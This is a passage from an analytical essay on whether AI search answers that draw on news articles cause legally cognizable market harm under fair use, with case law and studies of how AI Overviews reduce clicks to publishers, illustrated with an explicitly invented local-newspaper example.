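
D has the best claim to be transformative but the lowest score in both columns. It loses three points in the first column for using other reports, and two in each column for criticism that has no source. A gets full marks because a verbatim copy can't misreport what it copies. Optimizing only for this score would therefore encourage a company to quote everything.

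A low score in the table doesn't show that an answer made something new, either. An answer that took five facts from the Courier and invented five more would also get 5 of 10. Checking against every source helps a little, because D's score rises to 8 and the other answer's stays at 5. But D's two criticisms would still score the same as two invented claims.

The rules for splitting an answer into claims can hide its criticism of a source. The rules Xu and colleagues used exclude claims about the source itself, so they would drop D's statement that the Courier's tests don't support its last clause. The remark that people who distrust their water volunteer first is about the world, so it would stay in and count as "omitted". D would score 8 of 9, or 89 percent, which is the average for a Google AI Overview.

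A researcher could add a label for criticism and inference, and people would probably agree fairly often on when to use it. Those labels would show how much of an answer is new compared with its sources. But under *Warhol*, a new purpose matters more than new content, and counting claims doesn't show an answer's purpose.

### Errors under a publisher's name

When an answer gets the news wrong and credits a newspaper, the newspaper can lose both the visit and some of its reputation. In the same Ipsos research (Reeves, 2026, *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*), more than 90 percent of people trusted an answer that cited a source they completely trusted, compared with around 10 percent when they completely distrusted the source. A false attribution to a trusted newspaper therefore makes the error more believable.

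Publishers share the blame when AI answers contain errors. The EBU quotes BBC research in which 42 percent of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. Press Gazette's *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* reports that 35 percent of British adults agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. Both figures come from surveys, so the real loss of trust may be smaller.

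Copyright is little help against this, because an invented story may copy nothing, so the publishers suing Cohere turned to trademark law. According to Loeb & Loeb, the publishers allege that when retrieval is off and a user asks for a particular article, Cohere's model often makes one up and presents it under the publisher's name. They sued for trademark infringement and false designation of origin, which means misleading people about where the text came from.

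Judge McMahon let both claims continue in November 2025, alongside the copyright claim over summaries. She thought users might plausibly believe that the invented articles came from the publishers, especially since some publishers had announced licences with other AI companies. Cohere also raised nominative fair use, a defence for people who use a trademark just to refer to its owner. McMahon doubted it would apply but left the question for later.

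Comline, which won on trademark, named the true source of its abstracts, as output C does. If C had wrongly said that the Courier found 27 bad wells, the paper would have reason to complain, but its trademark case would be weaker than the one against Cohere. Readers are less likely to mistake one wrong sentence in a chatbot's answer for the Courier's own work than they are a whole fake article under its name.

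## Market harm: which lost readers and sales count in law

Nobody outside the AI company sees the copy of the Courier's article that the system fetched to write output C. A court judging that copy would mostly consider how much it harms the market for the article. This is the fourth fair use factor, which the Supreme Court has called the most important.

Displacement is the fall in visits or purchases that an AI answer causes. Market harm is the loss that counts against the copier under the fourth fair use factor. An answer can cause either one without the other, and a publisher can lose far more than counts as market harm.

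| What the publisher loses | Example | Does it count as market harm? |
|---|---|---|
| A reader who takes the copied expression instead of the original | Someone reads output A and skips the article | Yes |
| A reader who wanted only a fact | Someone learns from C that 19 wells failed | Generally not |
| A fee for a licence that the copier never bought | An AI company fetches the article without paying | Courts disagree |

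Criticism can also cost a publisher readers, but that loss doesn't count as market harm in copyright law. If D convinces people that the Courier's sampling was poor and they skip the article, the Courier has no copyright claim for losing those readers.

### A date in a snippet

The rule about readers who want only a fact comes from the Second Circuit's *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc* (2015), the *Google Books* case. The authors feared that people who found what they needed in a snippet wouldn't buy the book. Judge Leval agreed that this would sometimes happen. He imagined a student who needs the year in which Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. A search for "Roosevelt polio" brings up three lines from a 1981 book by Richard Thayer Goldberg, which give the year as 1921, and the student no longer needs the book. Leval reasoned as follows:

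1. The fourth factor protects the market for an author's expression, so it asks whether a copy competes with the original as a substitute.
2. The student wanted a date, which is a fact that Goldberg doesn't own.
3. The rest of Goldberg's three lines was of no use to the student.
4. The student therefore took nothing that copyright protects, and Goldberg's lost sale doesn't count.

Leval also thought the loss was too small to matter, since the fourth factor requires a "meaningful or significant effect". Readers who wanted Goldberg's prose would get very little of it. A snippet was an eighth of a page, a search term brought up at most three per book, and Google permanently blocked about 22 percent of each book. The plaintiffs' researchers searched for weeks and recovered less than 16 percent of any book.

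Even that figure overstated the danger, because the pieces were scattered. Leval said that showing every word of a book in alphabetical order would hardly replace the book. He added that a coherent block of 16 percent would raise "a very different question", and Output A is a coherent block of 30 percent.

### OpenAI's version for grounded answers

OpenAI argues that *Google Books* rules out market harm from Browse. Google was entitled to give a student a date from a book, and OpenAI says ChatGPT does the same when it reports a fact from a news article, without showing even three lines of the original. It adds that summarizing facts doesn't infringe, so a visit lost to such a summary can't be market harm. The publishers' experts say that ChatGPT replaces news because it satisfies people's demand for information. OpenAI replies that only demand for the publishers' expression counts in law,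 quoting a 2004 appeals ruling in support.

For simple questions, the argument is even stronger than Leval's, because an answer can give the Dow's latest high without copying anyone's sentence, whereas Google's snippets always reproduced an author's words. But OpenAI overstates the precedent. It quotes Leval as writing that such losses will generally occur "only in relation to interests" that copyright doesn't protect. The word "only" isn't in the opinion the court issued in October 2015, and Leval left room for some lost sales to count.

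His first premise, that the factor protects expression, is sound. His second is harder to apply to news. The student needed one date, but someone who asks what happened in Pell Creek wants the important facts selected and put in order, and copyright can protect that selection and order.

Google showed no snippets from dictionaries or cookbooks because a few lines might be all the searcher needed, and this also helps the publishers. Leval listed the exclusion among the reasons the snippets weren't substitutes, even though a list of ingredients is mostly fact. A few lines of a news story may also be all a reader needs, and Browse was built to satisfy the reader.

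The third premise fails for some answers. OpenAI says it wouldn't matter if Browse paraphrased facts from the articles, and that is right for an answer like C. But a paraphrase can copy an article's expression as well as its facts, as most of the abstracts did in *Nihon Keizai*, the ruling OpenAI cites at this point.

### Clips of Fox News

The publishers have a more recent precedent about news, the Second Circuit's *Fox News Network, LLC v. TVEyes, Inc.* (2018). TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock. For about $500 a month, a business could search the recordings by keyword and watch clips of up to ten minutes. Fox sued over 19 broadcasts, objecting to the clips but not to the search engine.

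Judge Dennis Jacobs found the clips "at least somewhat transformative", because clients could find the few minutes they needed in a large amount of programming. Judge Lewis Kaplan agreed with the result but doubted that the clips were transformative at all. The first factor slightly favoured TVEyes, but TVEyes lost because of the amount it showed and the harm to Fox's market.

TVEyes's clients watched the clips to learn the news, as Fox's own viewers did. Their interest in the facts didn't make the use harmless, because they received Fox's broadcast itself. News segments are short, so a ten-minute clip usually contained everything Fox had to say on a subject. An AI company therefore can't defend output A by saying that the output's readers only wanted to know about the wells.

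OpenAI can fairly answer that Browse doesn't replay anything. TVEyes "essentially republishes" its source, in Jacobs's words, whereas C republishes nothing. The TVEyes decision limits *Google Books* for services that deliver the original, but it doesn't make sales lost to the reuse of facts count as market harm.

The court also found market harm without needing to find that Fox had lost any viewers, the reverse of C. The loss it counted was the licence fee that TVEyes, or a similar service, should have paid.

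### If every chatbot did it

Under *Campbell*, a judge must also ask what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became unrestricted and widespread. OpenAI argues in a footnote that widespread use of facts would cause no harm that copyright recognizes, and that publishers who object can block its crawler.

OpenAI's argument is right about facts, because if losing one reader who wanted a fact isn't market harm in the legal sense, neither is losing a million. But newspapers have usually sold facts and prose together, so a reader who wanted the nitrate figures also paid for the reporter's sentences. If chatbots supply the facts without the prose, newspapers may lose the money that paid for testing 31 wells without suffering any legal market harm.

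The market-harm analysis changes if the answers take some expression. One borrowed image does the Courier almost no harm, but under *Campbell* a judge must consider the harm if all chatbots retold feature stories as closely as B does.

In *Kadrey*, Chhabria suggested that AI models would harm the market for news more than the market for novels. People choosing a news article want to learn about an event "clearly, accurately, and concisely", he wrote, while readers of a novel may care about its tone, plot and characters. He thought a model able to report current events accurately might greatly harm the market for print news.

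This helps publishers show that the harm could be large, but it weakens their argument that the harm counts in law. If readers of news mostly want information, the readers publishers lose are mostly like Leval's student. Chhabria avoided this difficulty by relying on market dilution, which counts competition from AI works that copy nothing. He reasoned that a model writes better competing works because it trained on authors' expression. That reasoning fits Browse less well, because a grounded answer about Pell Creek competes with the Courier by using its facts and gains little from the reporter's prose.

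### Who has to prove the harm

Fair use is a defence, so the copier must prove it, and TVEyes lost partly because it bore that burden. The publishers argue that OpenAI and Microsoft therefore bear the burden of proof on market harm, according to PayAuthors' summary of their October brief.

The rule helps copyright owners less than it seems to because, as Chhabria explained, the copier bears the burden on the defence as a whole, not on each factor separately. The owner may first have to identify the markets at stake. If the copier then produces evidence of no harm and the owner offers no data in reply, the copier wins the fourth factor. Meta won this way, although Chhabria admitted that the result might be "in significant tension with reality".

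OpenAI is trying to win in the same way. It has filed an economist's study that found no effect on visits to the publishers' sites, and it says the publishers' experts criticized the study but did not produce one of their own.

The publishers' best reply is *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), which, unlike *Kadrey*, binds Stein. The Internet Archive let people download identical copies of the publishers' books for free. The Second Circuit considered the market harm "self-evident", so it inferred harm without any data from the publishers and despite expert testimony that there was no harm. A court could make the same inference about a service that regularly produced outputs like A. Chhabria refused to make it for Llama, which would not reproduce any meaningful part of the authors' books.

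In any case, the burden of proof covers only harm that the law counts. If losing readers to C isn't market harm, OpenAI doesn't have to prove that nobody skipped the Courier after reading C.

### Unpaid licence fees

TVEyes had asked Fox for a licence, without success. The court held that this gave it no right to copy, and that a service worth so much to its clients should be willing to pay. The law professor Goldman, in *Video News Aggregator Loses Fair Use Defense*, called the reasoning circular. The objection runs like this:

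1. Anyone who copies without a licence has not paid the fee for one.
2. If the missing fee is market harm, every unlicensed use causes market harm.
3. But the copier owes a fee only if the use isn't fair.
4. A court that counts the fee has therefore assumed the answer to the question it is deciding.

The Second Circuit limits which lost licensing fees count as market harm in two ways. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), about a company that photocopied journal articles for its scientists, the court counted fees only from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". It also refuses to count fees for transformative uses. Go Syfert's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* quotes the court's rule that lost licensing revenue matters only when the use "serves as a substitute for the original".

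Judges have disagreed about whether lost licensing fees for AI training count as market harm. In *Bartz*, Alsup accepted that a market for training licences could develop, but said it "is not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit", as quoted by the copyright blog Copyhype. Chhabria called the authors' licensing argument a clear loser because, in his view, authors have no right to control such a market, whether or not it exists. By contrast, Sag recounts that the trial judge in *Ross* held that the effect on "a potential market for AI training data is enough".

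Alsup did count the sales lost to Anthropic's pirated copies. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Landmark Ruling on AI Copyright*, he found that those copies displaced demand for the authors' books copy for copy. This reasoning isn't circular, because the books were on sale and Anthropic hadn't paid for them. The nearest equivalent for a newspaper would be a crawler that got past a paywall without a subscription.

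Rights holders answer the circularity objection by pointing to licences that companies have already bought. The Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* argues that Alsup ignored an existing market. Copyhype cites an estimate that the licensing market is worth $2.5 billion and could reach $30 billion within a decade. OpenAI has signed deals with the Associated Press and News Corp, among others. In May 2025 The New York Times, while suing OpenAI, announced a licence that lets Amazon train on its journalism and show summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa. The Copyright Alliance (2026) tells Stein that robust licensing markets exist and that harm to them counts.

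The deals prove that companies will pay, but not that they had to. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) argues that licences bought for access or to avoid a lawsuit don't establish a broader market, and that licensing content on the scale of the internet is impossible. Chhabria doubted the second point and expected AI companies to find a way to pay if the law required it.

Some licences require something other than money. Rijo (2026), in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*, reports that the Wikimedia Foundation wants chatbots that fetch pages to follow the pages' licences. For Wikipedia that mainly means giving credit, so an answer without credit harms the foundation in a way that a calculation of lost fees would not include.

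The licensing deals probably matter more for grounding than for training. Alsup and Chhabria ignored the fees because they had found training highly transformative. If Stein decides that Browse serves the same purpose as the articles it fetches, that reason no longer applies, and Amazon's licence to show summaries becomes good evidence of a market that OpenAI avoided paying into. If he finds Browse transformative, the licence will probably count for little. The argument about fees therefore depends on the first factor and adds little to it.

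### The Courier's lost readers

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about the water in Pell Creek, and 300 of them would have opened the Courier's article without an AI answer. These figures and the others below are invented. The "safer rewrite" is B reordered, without its two images.

| Answer | People who open the article | Readers displaced | Readers lost because of copied expression |
|---|---|---|---|
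| Safer rewrite of B | 120 | 180 | 0 |
| B (close paraphrase) | 110 | 190 | 10 |
| C (three facts and a link) | 150 | 150 | 0 |

B displaces 190 readers, but the safer rewrite would also have displaced 180 of them. The other ten stayed away because B kept the kettle, the drain and the Courier's order. OpenAI argues that the law counts only the effect of using the Courier's expression. On that view, B's market harm is ten readers out of 300, which a judge might well call insignificant.

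A publisher's lawyer would object that the court in *TVEyes* didn't do this subtraction. Many of Fox's lost customers might have been content with a written summary of the news, and the court didn't ask how many. If Stein took the same approach, all 190 readers could count against B. But TVEyes supplied the broadcasts themselves, whereas B borrows only a little of the Courier's expression. It therefore seems fairer to count every reader for A but to do the subtraction for B.

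An AI company could estimate the last column by randomly showing users either B or the safer rewrite, then comparing how many in each group clicked through. The company has a reason to run this test because it has the burden of proving fair use. But the result would cover only one article, and *Campbell* also requires a judgment about what would happen if such answers were common.

C is simpler. It displaces 150 readers, half of those who would have come, but its text causes no market harm because those readers took only facts from it. That would be true even if they were the Courier's most loyal subscribers. C would be just as lawful without the link.

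Unfair competition law might also help the paper. In 1918 the Supreme Court ruled that a news agency had competed unfairly by taking a rival's reports. The court also agreed that nobody owns the news, and OpenAI cites the case for that point. Unfair competition claims of this kind, called "hot news" claims, seldom succeed now. Fox lost one against TVEyes in the trial court and didn't appeal that ruling.

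The Courier's remaining copyright claim over C is for a licence fee. The system copied the whole article to write 40 words, and other publishers sell that kind of access. If Stein finds that fetching isn't transformative, the Courier could argue that a market for licensing small local papers is at least "likely to be developed". *Google Books* is a serious obstacle to that argument. Leval gave no weight there to licences for reading substantial parts of a book, because Google's service gave out only limited information. Even if the Courier won, its market harm would be the price of one licence and wouldn't include the 150 readers.

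## User behaviour: measuring whether people stop visiting the source

The Courier's 150 lost readers came from made-up figures. A real newspaper can count the people who opened its article, but not the people who would have opened it if a chatbot hadn't answered their question first. Displacement depends on both numbers:

displacement = (visits without the AI answer − visits with it) ÷ visits without it

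Output C left the Courier with 150 of its 300 readers, so it displaced (300 − 150) ÷ 300, or 50 percent, of them. The result is negative if an answer brings a source more readers than the source would otherwise have had. Google says its AI Overviews can do this through their links.

"Visits without the answer" is a counterfactual. It means the visits the same people would have made if they had asked the same question and got no AI answer. Nobody can observe this, so every study has to use a substitute, and much of the disagreement between studies comes from which substitute they chose.

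### Comparing searches with and without an answer

The obvious comparison is with searches where no AI answer appeared. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for the Pew Research Center in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, using a month of browsing records collected from 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18 percent of the panel's Google searches produced an AI Overview.

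| What people did next | Page with an Overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | 1% | Not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The formula gives 47 percent for 15 and 8, but that figure doesn't measure displacement, because Google doesn't choose at random which searches get an Overview. Questions and longer queries get them more often. Someone who types "how many ounces in a pound" might not have clicked on anything even without an Overview, while someone who types the name of a newspaper wants to visit its site. Some of the gap could therefore have existed before Google introduced Overviews.

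The researchers adjusted for each query's length and grammar and for each person's habits. For short queries, the odds of a click were still only about half as high when an AI Overview appeared, and the gap narrowed as queries got longer. But the researchers could adjust only for what they had measured, and they make no claim about cause.

The researchers also collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, so some searches they labelled as having an Overview may not have shown one at the time. Google criticised the study for "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reports.

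### Hiding the Overviews at random

A better substitute for the missing number is a second group of people who differ from the first only by chance. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, built one this way:

1. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the United States, who installed an extension for the Chrome browser. It recorded their searches and clicks.
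2. Software assigned each person at random to one of three groups. One group of 396 saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension hid AI Overviews. The remaining 295 went to AI Mode, Google's chatbot version of search.
3. Whenever Google sent an Overview to someone in the hidden group, the extension removed it and moved the other results up to fill the space.
4. The extension followed each person for two weeks.

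The extension still recorded which searches would have shown an Overview, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kind of search with and without one. The clicks below are visits to outside websites, excluding advertisements.

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per search, where Google had an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Share of those searches with no click | 72% | 54% |
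| Clicks per search, where Google had none | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Clicks per search, all searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Displacement on searches with an Overview is (0.61 − 0.38) ÷ 0.61, or 38 percent. Searches that ended without a click became a third more common. The third row is a check on the method, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. The two groups clicked at nearly the same rate there, as expected if they differed only by chance.

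In the left-hand column, which covers people who saw Google as usual, searches with an Overview got 40 percent fewer clicks than searches without one. This is close to the experimental result, so Google's choice of which searches get an Overview distorted the simpler comparison very little in this sample. The Pew figures are probably more trustworthy than their caveats suggest, though nobody could have known that without the experiment.

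Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June. According to PPC Land, the new figures are 0.62 clicks without an Overview and 0.37 with one, a fall of 39.8 percent, and a 34.5 percent rise in searches with no click.

The effect came almost entirely from Overviews at the top of the page. Hiding those raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while hiding Overviews lower down made no difference. Google decides where each Overview goes, so the position may not be the cause. Google may put Overviews at the top for questions that a short text can answer. The revised paper also splits searches by type. In the 71 percent of searches where people were looking for information, they clicked less when they saw an Overview. When people were trying to reach a particular site or buy something, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

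The extra visits in the group with Overviews hidden were no worse than the rest on any of three measures: how often people went straight back to the results, how often they left within ten seconds, and how long they stayed. They should have been worse if, as Google has said, the clicks people still make after an Overview are "higher-quality".

People with and without Overviews gave nearly the same ratings, around 4 out of 5, for their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it. More than 95 percent either noticed no change or weren't sure. Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews take traffic from publishers without a measurable benefit to users. The evidence on traffic is stronger than the evidence on benefit, because a five-point scale may not pick up a small but worthwhile gain, such as saving ten seconds on a search. Satisfaction ratings also don't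 measure accuracy, and Xu and colleagues found that cited pages failed to support about a tenth of the claims in Overviews.

Overviews could also make up for lost clicks by encouraging people to search more. The experiment found no clear change in the number of searches, but this is weak evidence because the margin of error was about 17 searches either way, on an average of 98 per person. Total clicks per person are better evidence, since they already include the effect of any extra searching. On searches with an Overview, people who saw Overviews made about 16 clicks each over the two weeks, 32 percent fewer than the 23.5 or so made by people who didn't.

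### Who took part

Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but it doesn't make them typical of the public. Agarwal and Sen recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. To qualify, people had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. PPC Land reports that 3,710 people began the screening and 1,065 got through it. The rest failed the entry rules, didn't finish the survey or install the extension, or had browsed too little.

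The sample could make the estimate too low or too high. Overviews reduced clicks to publishers by 0.32 per search among people over 37 and by 0.18 among younger people. The average participant was 38, younger than the average American adult, so the effect across all adults may be larger. But Overviews also had a larger effect on people who are comfortable with AI tools, and people who take paid online surveys are probably more comfortable with them than most.

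The experiment's biggest gap is phones, because the extension worked only on desktop computers. An Overview fills more of a small screen, and Chapekis and colleagues point out that a phone may show none of the sources until the user taps for more. Displacement is therefore probably higher on phones, but this experiment didn't test that.

Agarwal and Sen (2026) registered the design of *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* on 6 January, the day before recruitment began. They had already named clicks as a main outcome, so they couldn't have chosen it later to get a striking result. They hoped to recruit about 1,500 people, but calculated that 125 in each group would be enough to detect a five-point change in clicks.

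The AI Mode results are much less reliable. People given AI Mode made 0.36 clicks per search, 31 percent fewer than people who saw ordinary Google. But many gave up, either removing the extension or installing another one that forced Google back to a plain list of links. Those who stayed may have been people who liked chatbot answers and clicked less anyway, in which case 31 percent is too high. The counting rule makes the drop look smaller, because it treats a whole conversation as one search and credits that search with every click. Agarwal and Sen call the comparison exploratory. Even the people who stayed rated AI Mode about a point lower than others rated ordinary Google.

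### Wikipedia's 15 percent, and then 5

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) examines what happened to one website, Wikipedia, which an experiment on a thousand people can't show. Wikipedia publishes traffic figures for each article. Google began testing Overviews in the United States on 22 March 2024 and didn't introduce them in other countries until 15 August, so the change affected English Wikipedia months before other editions.

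The paper uses difference-in-differences, which takes the change in traffic for the group that got Overviews and subtracts the change over the same period for a group that didn't. Anything that affects both groups alike, such as a slow summer, cancels out. The February version compared 52,262 English articles with the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, and found that Overviews had cut views of the English ones by about 15 percent.

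The averages in that version show where most of the 15 percent came from. The second row combines the four languages, weighted by number of articles.

| Average daily views per article | Before | After | Change in views | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | −242 | −16.6% |
| Other four languages | 153 | 133 | −21 | −13.5% |

The average English article fell from 1,458 views a day to 1,216, a loss of 242, while articles in the other languages lost an average of 21. The study subtracted 21 from 242 to get 221 views, or 15 percent of 1,458. This assumes that without Overviews the English article would also have lost 21 views a day, although it had almost ten times the audience. If its views had instead fallen by the same 13.5 percent as the others, it would have ended at 1,261, and the actual figure is less than 4 percent below that.

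Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan counted views because a publisher's income depends on them, and because some models based on percentages can mislead when one group is far larger than the other. But as a result, they attributed to Overviews a fall that was mostly happening everywhere.

The revision of 27 October 2026 uses a model of proportional change. It also changes the comparison languages to German and French, covers about 500,000 articles for each, and counts only visits from search engines. English search traffic fell 5.45 percent relative to German and 4.82 percent relative to French. Overviews directly affect visits from search, so counting only those visits should have raised the estimate. The switch to proportions therefore probably explains most of the drop in the estimate.

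The new estimate passes some sensible tests. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found no significant effect when they pretended that Overviews had arrived in March 2024, using only data from before the full US launch in May. But a comparison with the Japanese edition over a shorter period gave a fall of 16.5 percent. They reasonably treat that result as support for the direction of the effect but not its size, because the Japanese edition's readers are so different. Still, an estimate that triples when the comparison language changes isn't precise. The evidence that English Wikipedia lost search visits is good, and 5 percent is the best available guess at the size of the loss.

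### Sites that gained

Some sources may gain from Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues that found more activity on Reddit, the discussion site. This is plausible because Reddit is one of the sites that Overviews cite most, and readers can't join a discussion in a summary. But more activity doesn't necessarily mean more visits from Google, and some Reddit shareholders are suing the company over traffic they fear it is losing to Overviews.

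Economists have found traffic gains before, in research on Google News, which shows headlines and links from many newspapers. Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker found in 2017 that traffic to other publishers fell after Google News removed stories from the Associated Press, a news agency. Spanish newspapers also lost visits when Google News left Spain in 2014. These findings suggest that the service was sending readers to publishers, who had accused it of taking them. Tucker has since given evidence for Microsoft in the New York litigation.

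These studies are a poor guide to AI answers because an answer often removes the reason to click that a headline gives. Output C could still lead someone who had never heard of the Courier to visit it, as Google News can, and the formula would then give a negative number for that reader.

### ChatGPT and the publishers suing OpenAI

The experiment and the Wikipedia study are both about Google, whereas the publishers in New York are suing over ChatGPT and Copilot. OpenAI's main evidence on traffic is an analysis by Avi Goldfarb, an economist it hired. OpenAI reports that Goldfarb used data on individuals to see whether starting to use ChatGPT changed how often they visited the publishers' websites, and found no impact. There was too little data on individuals for The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting, so he examined those sites' overall traffic and again found no impact.

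Data on individuals is a good starting point, because it can follow the same person over time. But several things could hide a real loss:

- **Choice.** People decide for themselves when to start using ChatGPT. Someone who starts because a new job involves a lot of research may also read more news, and the extra visits would cover up any that ChatGPT displaced.
- **Mixture.** Most of what people do with ChatGPT has nothing to do with news. ChatGPT also couldn't look anything up when it launched in November 2022, so early adopters weren't getting grounded answers at first.
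- **Precision.** A finding of no impact is only as informative as the smallest impact that the data could have revealed.

OpenAI's brief also points to the publishers' success. The Times passed 12 million subscribers in 2025, and its revenue has grown substantially since ChatGPT appeared. Kint, who speaks for publishers, replies that company-wide growth is not evidence about each use of each work. His logic is right, because a site can grow while AI answers displace some of its visits. If visits rose from 100 to 110 but would have risen to 120 without AI answers, the site grew by 10 percent but lost about 8 percent of the visits it would have had.

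The publishers' evidence also has gaps. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that Microsoft recorded lower click-through rates for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis in Copilot than in ordinary Bing searches. The figures are redacted in the public version of the brief. The comparison has the same weakness as Pew's, because people may choose Copilot for questions they want answered without clicking through.

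The publishers also quote the head of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, who said that in 2015 Google copied two pages for every visitor it sent back. By June 2025 the ratio was 18 to 1 for Google and 1,500 to 1 for OpenAI. These ratios show how one-sided the exchange has become, but not how many visitors the publishers would have had without AI answers. OpenAI's ratio would double if it fetched every page twice, even if no newspaper lost a reader.

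Google is another complication, because a newspaper whose search traffic fell after May 2024 may have lost it to AI Overviews rather than ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted more evidence of Google's effect on the Times, but Whitford and Rubenfeld (2025) report that a magistrate judge refused to extend the period OpenAI could investigate to cover the launch of Overviews. The refusal will make it harder for either side to say who caused any loss.

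### How all of these can be true

The results run from 40 percent fewer clicks to no effect at all, but they answer different questions.

| Evidence | What it compares | Which visits it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Sen | Overview shown or hidden at random | Clicks from searches with an Overview | 38–40% fewer |
| Agarwal and Sen | The same groups | Clicks from all Google searches | 19% fewer |
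| Chapekis and colleagues | Pages with and without an Overview | Visits to Google that led to a result | 8% against 15% |
| Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan | English Wikipedia with German and French | All arrivals from search engines | About 5% fewer |
| Goldfarb, for OpenAI | People's take-up of ChatGPT | Visits to the publishers' sites | No effect |

The gap between 38 and 5 percent arises mostly because many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States and Google shows an Overview for only some searches. The share of searches with an Overview was 18 percent in the Pew panel and 42 percent in the experiment a year later. If half of the search visits came from places with Overviews, and each Overview cut clicks by 38 percent, Wikipedia would lose between about 3 percent (0.5 × 0.18 × 0.38) and about 8 percent (0.5 × 0.42 × 0.38). The revised estimate falls inside that range.

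The same arithmetic explains how Goldfarb could find no effect while individual answers displaced many readers. Suppose the Courier's website gets 100,000 visits a month, and half of the 300 people who would have come to read about the wells read C instead. The site loses 150 visits, or 0.15 percent of its monthly total, which is too little for a study of total traffic to detect. Neither result would be wrong, but a court judging the use of one article needs the 50 percent figure more than the 0.15 percent figure.

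This reconciliation doesn't show that ChatGPT displaces anybody. The best evidence of displacement comes from Google, where people have long gone to find websites. ChatGPT may attract questions that would never have led to a newspaper. Finding out would require an experiment like Agarwal and Sen's inside ChatGPT, which OpenAI is much better placed to run than its opponents.

### Click-through rates in court

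Judges have used evidence like this before. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), from the same New York court, the monitoring service Meltwater sent its clients excerpts of news stories that mentioned their chosen keywords. Meltwater compared itself to a search engine that helps people find articles, but Judge Denise Cote found that its clients very seldom opened the articles, and did so far less often than Google News users. She treated the service as a substitute for the news sites and rejected its fair use defence.

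A click-through rate divides clicks by excerpts shown, so it doesn't measure displacement. A company tracking its own name might receive thousands of excerpts from articles that it would never have looked up. Cote's figures therefore couldn't show how many readers the Associated Press had lost. They were good evidence, though, that Meltwater's service mostly didn't lead people to the news, contrary to the company's claim.

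When an AI company defends its answers as a way of finding sources, as OpenAI does in stressing that Browse gives links, we can test that defense by measuring whether users visit those sources. Google's Overviews do poorly on this test, since only 1 percent of visits in the Pew panel led to a cited source. Agarwal and Sen report that links inside Overviews produced about 8 percent of all clicks in their experiment. They add that their work can't settle whether an answer is substantially similar to an article or whether a use is fair.

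### What clicks miss

A browser extension can record that someone read about Pell Creek and didn't open the Courier, but not whether that person wanted the nitrate figure or the reporter's story. This matters because generally only readers lost to copied expression count under the fourth fair use factor. Splitting searches by type doesn't show what the person wanted either, because someone who types "Pell Creek wells" might want either one.

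Counting clicks also gives every visit equal weight, although some visits are worth much more to a publisher than others. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a page earns its owner between $9 and $31 in advertising per thousand views. At those rates, the roughly 100 million search visits that English Wikipedia lost each month would have earned a website with advertising between $0.9 million and $3.1 million. The Courier's 150 displaced readers would have earned it between $1.35 and $4.62.

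Advertising is the smaller part of a newspaper's loss on a story like this. If one visitor in 500 went on to buy a subscription at $100 a year, the same 150 visits would have been worth another $30 in the first year. Agarwal and Sen argue more generally that a visit can start a relationship with a reader, teach the publisher what its audience likes, and build its name, so they doubt that paying publishers for each citation would make up for the lost traffic.

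Company accounts show income, but too many things affect income for the accounts to isolate the effect of AI answers. The Times reported in August 2026 that its digital advertising revenue had risen 20.7 percent in a year. The next day Ziff Davis wrote down the value of its health websites by $54.8 million as their advertising revenue fell. ChatGPT may or may not have contributed to either change.

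The Pew study recorded only what people did immediately after a search, which overstates the loss. A person who read an Overview at breakfast and opened the newspaper's site at lunch counted as lost. The study also understates the loss when people would have read several pages. About 40 percent of Wikipedia's traffic consists of readers moving from one article to another, so a reader who never arrives may represent more than one lost page view.

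### An experiment on B and C

Nobody has measured displacement for a close paraphrase and a short factual answer separately. Agarwal and Sen's method could do it with a few changes. An extension that can remove an Overview can also put a different answer in its place. The experiment might go like this:

1. Researchers choose several hundred recent feature stories. For each one they prepare an answer like C, an answer like B, and a safer rewrite of B.
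2. Editors who work for neither side check that B and its rewrite match in facts, length and links. Otherwise a difference in visits could come from any of those.
3. Software assigns each person at random to one kind of answer, or to no answer. Everyone sees the same list of search results underneath.
4. Before the page loads, a small share of people say whether they want a particular fact or the whole story.
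5. The extension counts visits to the source by any route over the following week, and the publishers report new subscriptions.

The invented Pell Creek figures show what the results might look like.

| What people see | Share who open the article | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | 30% | – |
| C (three facts and a link) | 15% | 50% |
| Safer rewrite of B | 12% | 60% |
| B (close paraphrase) | 11% | 63% |

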